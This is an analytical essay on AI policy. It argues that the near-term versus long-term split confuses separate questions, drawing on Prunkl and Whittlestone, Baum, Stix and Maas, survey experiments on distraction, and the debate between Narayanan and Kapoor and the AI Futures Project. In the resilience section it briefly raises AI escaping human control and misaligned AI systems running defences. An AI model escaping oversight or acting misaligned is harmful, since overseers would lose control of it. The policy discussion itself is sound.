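When Brundage divided AI policy into short-term and long-term issues in 2017, AI that does AI research plainly belonged with the long-term ones. Companies now use AI for some of that research every day, though the disasters people fear from this use haven't happened. A ministry with one team for current problems and another for future ones would struggle to decide which team should handle AI that does AI research.

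### Four questions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the two labels mix up four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon it will affect society, how well people understand the problem, and how extreme the harm could be. Each answer is a matter of degree, and an issue can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another.

Writers often switch between these questions without saying so. Brundage defined short-term issues by when they arise, but long-term issues mainly by how advanced AI would have to be. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, citing a survey in which experts didn't expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for worrying didn't depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about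 how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

The table applies the four questions to three of the technologies discussed so far.

| | Police face matching | Autonomous weapons | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Existing systems are enough | Existing for the Harpy; more advanced for a weapon that understands a commander's intent | Existing for well-defined tasks; more advanced for choosing what to research |
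| Impacts | Mistaken stops now; a loss of political freedom could last for generations | Use in war now; lasting shifts in military power later | Faster model development now; effects on everyone else later, perhaps within a few years |
| Certainty | Good on error rates, poor on whether cameras deter protest | Good on how one weapon works, poor on how two armies' weapons would interact | Poor |
| Extremity | Usually one person at a time, unless it helps a government stay in power for good | From a few deaths to a war nobody intended | Possibly the largest of the three |

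Other people would fill in some of these cells differently, but no column is consistently near or far.

A simple split also hides some combinations, such as the lasting effects of AI that exists now or soon will. Prunkl and Whittlestone mostly study these effects because they think other researchers have neglected them. The permanent cameras planned for Oxford Street are an example. The software is ordinary, but if Londoners get used to cameras that recognise them, a later government may find it easy to use the cameras against its opponents.

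Lawmakers already answer the four questions separately, though they rarely describe it that way. When they set a compute threshold, they are guessing about capabilities. The FRONTIER Act's harm clause addresses extremity with its figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, and certainty with the word "foreseeable". Lawmakers can write all of these provisions without saying in which decade the harm will happen.

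### Backing the same rule for different reasons

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018), who studies catastrophic risks, thinks the near-term and long-term camps, which he calls presentists and futurists, waste effort arguing with each other. He would rather distinguish people who develop AI to benefit society from people who develop it for its intellectual interest. Presentists and futurists who care about society could then work together on professional norms, technical research and policy.

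Baum's (2016) clearest example is avoiding side effects. A drone programmed to kill terrorists should not also kill civilians, and a superintelligence built to work on the stock market should not physically attack people. Baum points out that both cases require a machine that can pursue a goal without causing unintended harm, which was an unsolved technical problem at the time.

Baum also argues that regulating current AI trains the lawyers and officials who will have to regulate future AI. The EU's experience supports him, because negotiators already working on a law about uses of AI were able to add rules for models fairly quickly.

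He is less convincing about how to write laws that last. He repeats a suggestion to use general wording, such as "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". That rule would never go out of date, but no company could tell whether it had complied. His proposed realignment also distinguishes between people less well now that the largest AI companies all claim to be working for society's benefit.

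Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed a form of cooperation that requires less common ground. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people accept a rule without agreeing on why it is right. This makes sense when the underlying dispute won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. The approach helped governments with very different views of where rights come from agree on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

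Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that government agencies need a warrant to buy people's location records. A civil liberties group supports the rule because the police could use the records to find out who attended last week's protest. Another group supports it because a government that could watch everyone might never lose power, and its values could then shape the next thousand years. The same clause satisfies both groups, so neither has to persuade the other.

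The agreement might break down as soon as an agency asked for an exception to look for someone building a pathogen, because the second group might well accept the exception and the first might not. Stix and Maas recognise that people who skip the argument about reasons don't know how far they agree. They also warn that people might settle on one policy too early, when a longer discussion would have led both sides to a better one.

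Vague agreements are even worse. Everyone can support "responsible AI development" because it doesn't require anything in particular. "Independent audits" is only slightly better, since one group may imagine an auditor testing a face-matching model on people of different races, while the other imagines a biologist checking whether a chatbot could help make a virus. A bill would have to specify which audits it means, and might fund only one kind.

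Stix and Maas support their case with historical examples. Scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles. Nanotechnology researchers, however, quarrelled in public in 2003 and, according to Stix and Maas, missed a chance to shape policy. A few selected examples can't show that unity made the difference, but they make it plausible that legislators listen more to experts who want the same thing.

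### What the division gets right

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety do different work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the words that appear in papers from the two fields. Labour conditions and the environment come up much more in the ethics papers. Words for catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in a model, appear only in the safety papers.

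A count of words can exaggerate the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, because the two fields may have different names for the same problem. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), "accountability" in ethics and "scalable oversight" in safety both concern how people can reliably supervise complex systems. But the paper also describes a difference in aims. Safety researchers treat alignment, which means getting AI to act as people intend, as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. For example, a face-matching system could do exactly what the police want and still be unjust.

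For a regulator, the practical differences are easiest to see by comparing two particular harms.

| | A mistaken stop after a false match | An attack with a pathogen that a model helped to design |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Police records and tests of error rates | Capability tests and experts' forecasts |
| Expertise | Statistics and discrimination law | Biology and security |
| Victims | Particular people, who can complain | Unknown until it happens |
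| Remedy | Compensation, a stricter threshold or a court order | Prevention, vaccines and control of the outbreak |

These differences are a good reason to have separate offices with separate staff. A separate category for present harms also guards against what Krafft and colleagues feared, that definitions would favour future systems over those already in use. But the differences have little to do with time, since someone could carry out the attack next year and the police could still be stopping the wrong people in 2050.

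Dividing harms into near-term and long-term can also hide who suffers them. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes the risks to poorer countries well. It mentions misinformation that had spread in Kenya before large language models existed. A British or American list of "current" problems could easily leave that out.

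### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some people defend the division to protect attention and money for existing problems. In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. A House of Lords committee later gave policymakers a similar warning, though it accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

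Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this on 10,800 people in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first and third were in the United States, and the second was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

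The table shows how headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, repeated measures from the first two.

| Rating | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
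| Impact of immediate harms, from 1 to 10 | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, from 1 to 10 | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, not significant |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses, and some would appear to be confirmed by chance. Only the drop of 0.42 suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the larger experiment. That experiment can't rule out a small effect, since its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. But a drop of 0.2 points on a ten-point scale would hardly justify asking people to stop discussing extinction. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

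*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes too far in treating this result as proof that the distraction claim is false. The experiments measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, and participants didn't have to choose between concerns. Someone can become more worried about several risks at once, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to decide how many to give to facial recognition and how many to pathogens.

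To test the claim about legislators, researchers would need to compare hearings, staff time and enforcement budgets before and after extinction became a common topic. Existing counts don't do this. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from a group that expects very fast progress, estimates that conference papers on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one. It also reports that Microsoft alone had more than 400 people working on responsible AI, while perhaps 125 corporate researchers worldwide worked on alignment. The second figure depends on a projection from 2022. Both comparisons suggest that present harms still attracted more researchers than alignment did, but neither shows how many they would have attracted if extinction had not become a common topic.

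A bill can also sacrifice present protections without anyone losing interest in them, so surveys of public concern would not reveal the trade. For example, the Great American AI Act's override of state laws might have ruled out state-required bias tests for face-matching models.

People worried about extinction have a practical reason to talk about smaller harms too. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not led people to take sustained action, partly because people avoid thinking about death. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

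### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both sides pay too little attention to how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but remained under human control. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building products that use them, and getting people to adopt those products. Each stage takes time, so they expect the large economic effects to take decades.

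Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have moved towards questions about the future, though their critics often assume they are dismissive of AI. Their newsletter used to be called *AI Snake Oil* and dealt with present-day and near-term effects. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* explains that they renamed it to concentrate on the "medium-term future", which a division into near-term and long-term leaves out.

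*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, favours resilience over other policies. Resilience is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders more carefully, and governments could pay security experts to find flaws in the computers of hospitals and schools. These measures would help whether an attacker used a current AI model, a future one or no AI.

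Kapoor and Narayanan concede in that reply that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse. A bank may need years to reorganise itself around AI, but a criminal only needs access to a model. They still want governments to be wary of interventions that come before there is evidence of harm, restrict people who aren't directly responsible for it, or bypass ordinary lawmaking. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models in June arguably did all three.

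Resilience is a good answer to attacks by people if governments pay for it, but Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments mostly haven't. It is a weaker answer to AI that escapes human control. The AI Futures Project objects that better defences won't help if the AI systems running them are also misaligned.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, replace the timeline with two questions: does someone take seriously AI's potential to transform society, and do they take seriously the obstacles that slow that transformation? They answer yes to both, and have founded a research organisation on that basis. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask how regulators could make trials faster and still keep them safe, rather than treating the delay as a reason to relax or assuming that superintelligence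 will remove it.

The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that AI would begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. The critics' best argument is that this loop wouldn't be delayed even if hospitals and courts are slow to adopt new tools, because an AI company can use its newest model for research the day it is ready.

Kapoor and colleagues take self-improvement seriously, and they reply with tests of current AI. They had advanced agents carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This fits the weak judgement METR found in models and counts against the claim that the self-improvement loop has already started. It is much less informative about 2028, because a single set of tests can't show how fast agents are improving at this kind of work.

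The two groups want many of the same laws. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the other group supported transparency about safety measures, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that a secret, rapid improvement in AI would be dangerous. Their statement is close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, and it is more useful than most such statements because it names specific policies.

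Narayanan and Kapoor could support the same audit as the AI Futures Project but disagree about whether a bad result should stop a company from training its next model. The AI Futures Project doubts that very advanced AI can be kept safe without solving alignment, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other kinds of control to work.

### When the law takes longer than the forecast

In 2016 Baum described superintelligence as perhaps "decades or centuries away". In the *Asterisk* article, the three AI Futures authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Those dates are unusually early, though they are two to four years later than the same authors' estimates in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next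 50 years.

All five authors thought that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics, because an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026.

Legislators can see the problem with timing without deciding whose forecast is right. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in July 2027, most of it would not apply until January 2029, 18 months later. That delay hardly matters if strong AGI is decades away, but if the median date is 2030, there is a substantial chance that strong AGI arrives before the main rules take effect.

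Some supposedly near-term rules are taking longer than the long-term ones. The EU already applies its duties for the most capable general-purpose models, but not yet its high-risk rules for face matching. States won't decide until after 2028 whether the UN's rules on autonomous weapons should be binding.

"Long-term" is still useful for describing how long an effect lasts. A six-month camera trial and a permanent camera network may use the same software, but the permanent network needs stronger safeguards because a future government will inherit it. Lawmakers could require a fresh vote every few years to keep the network running. They could do the same for a federal override of state AI laws.

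To time a rule, lawmakers need to compare when the harm could plausibly begin with when officials could start enforcing the rule. Companies could begin reporting serious incidents within weeks because they already have the information, but a licensing office first has to hire experts and write tests. Congress could therefore bring the SAFE AI Act's simplest reporting duties into force as early as the Act's emergency powers.
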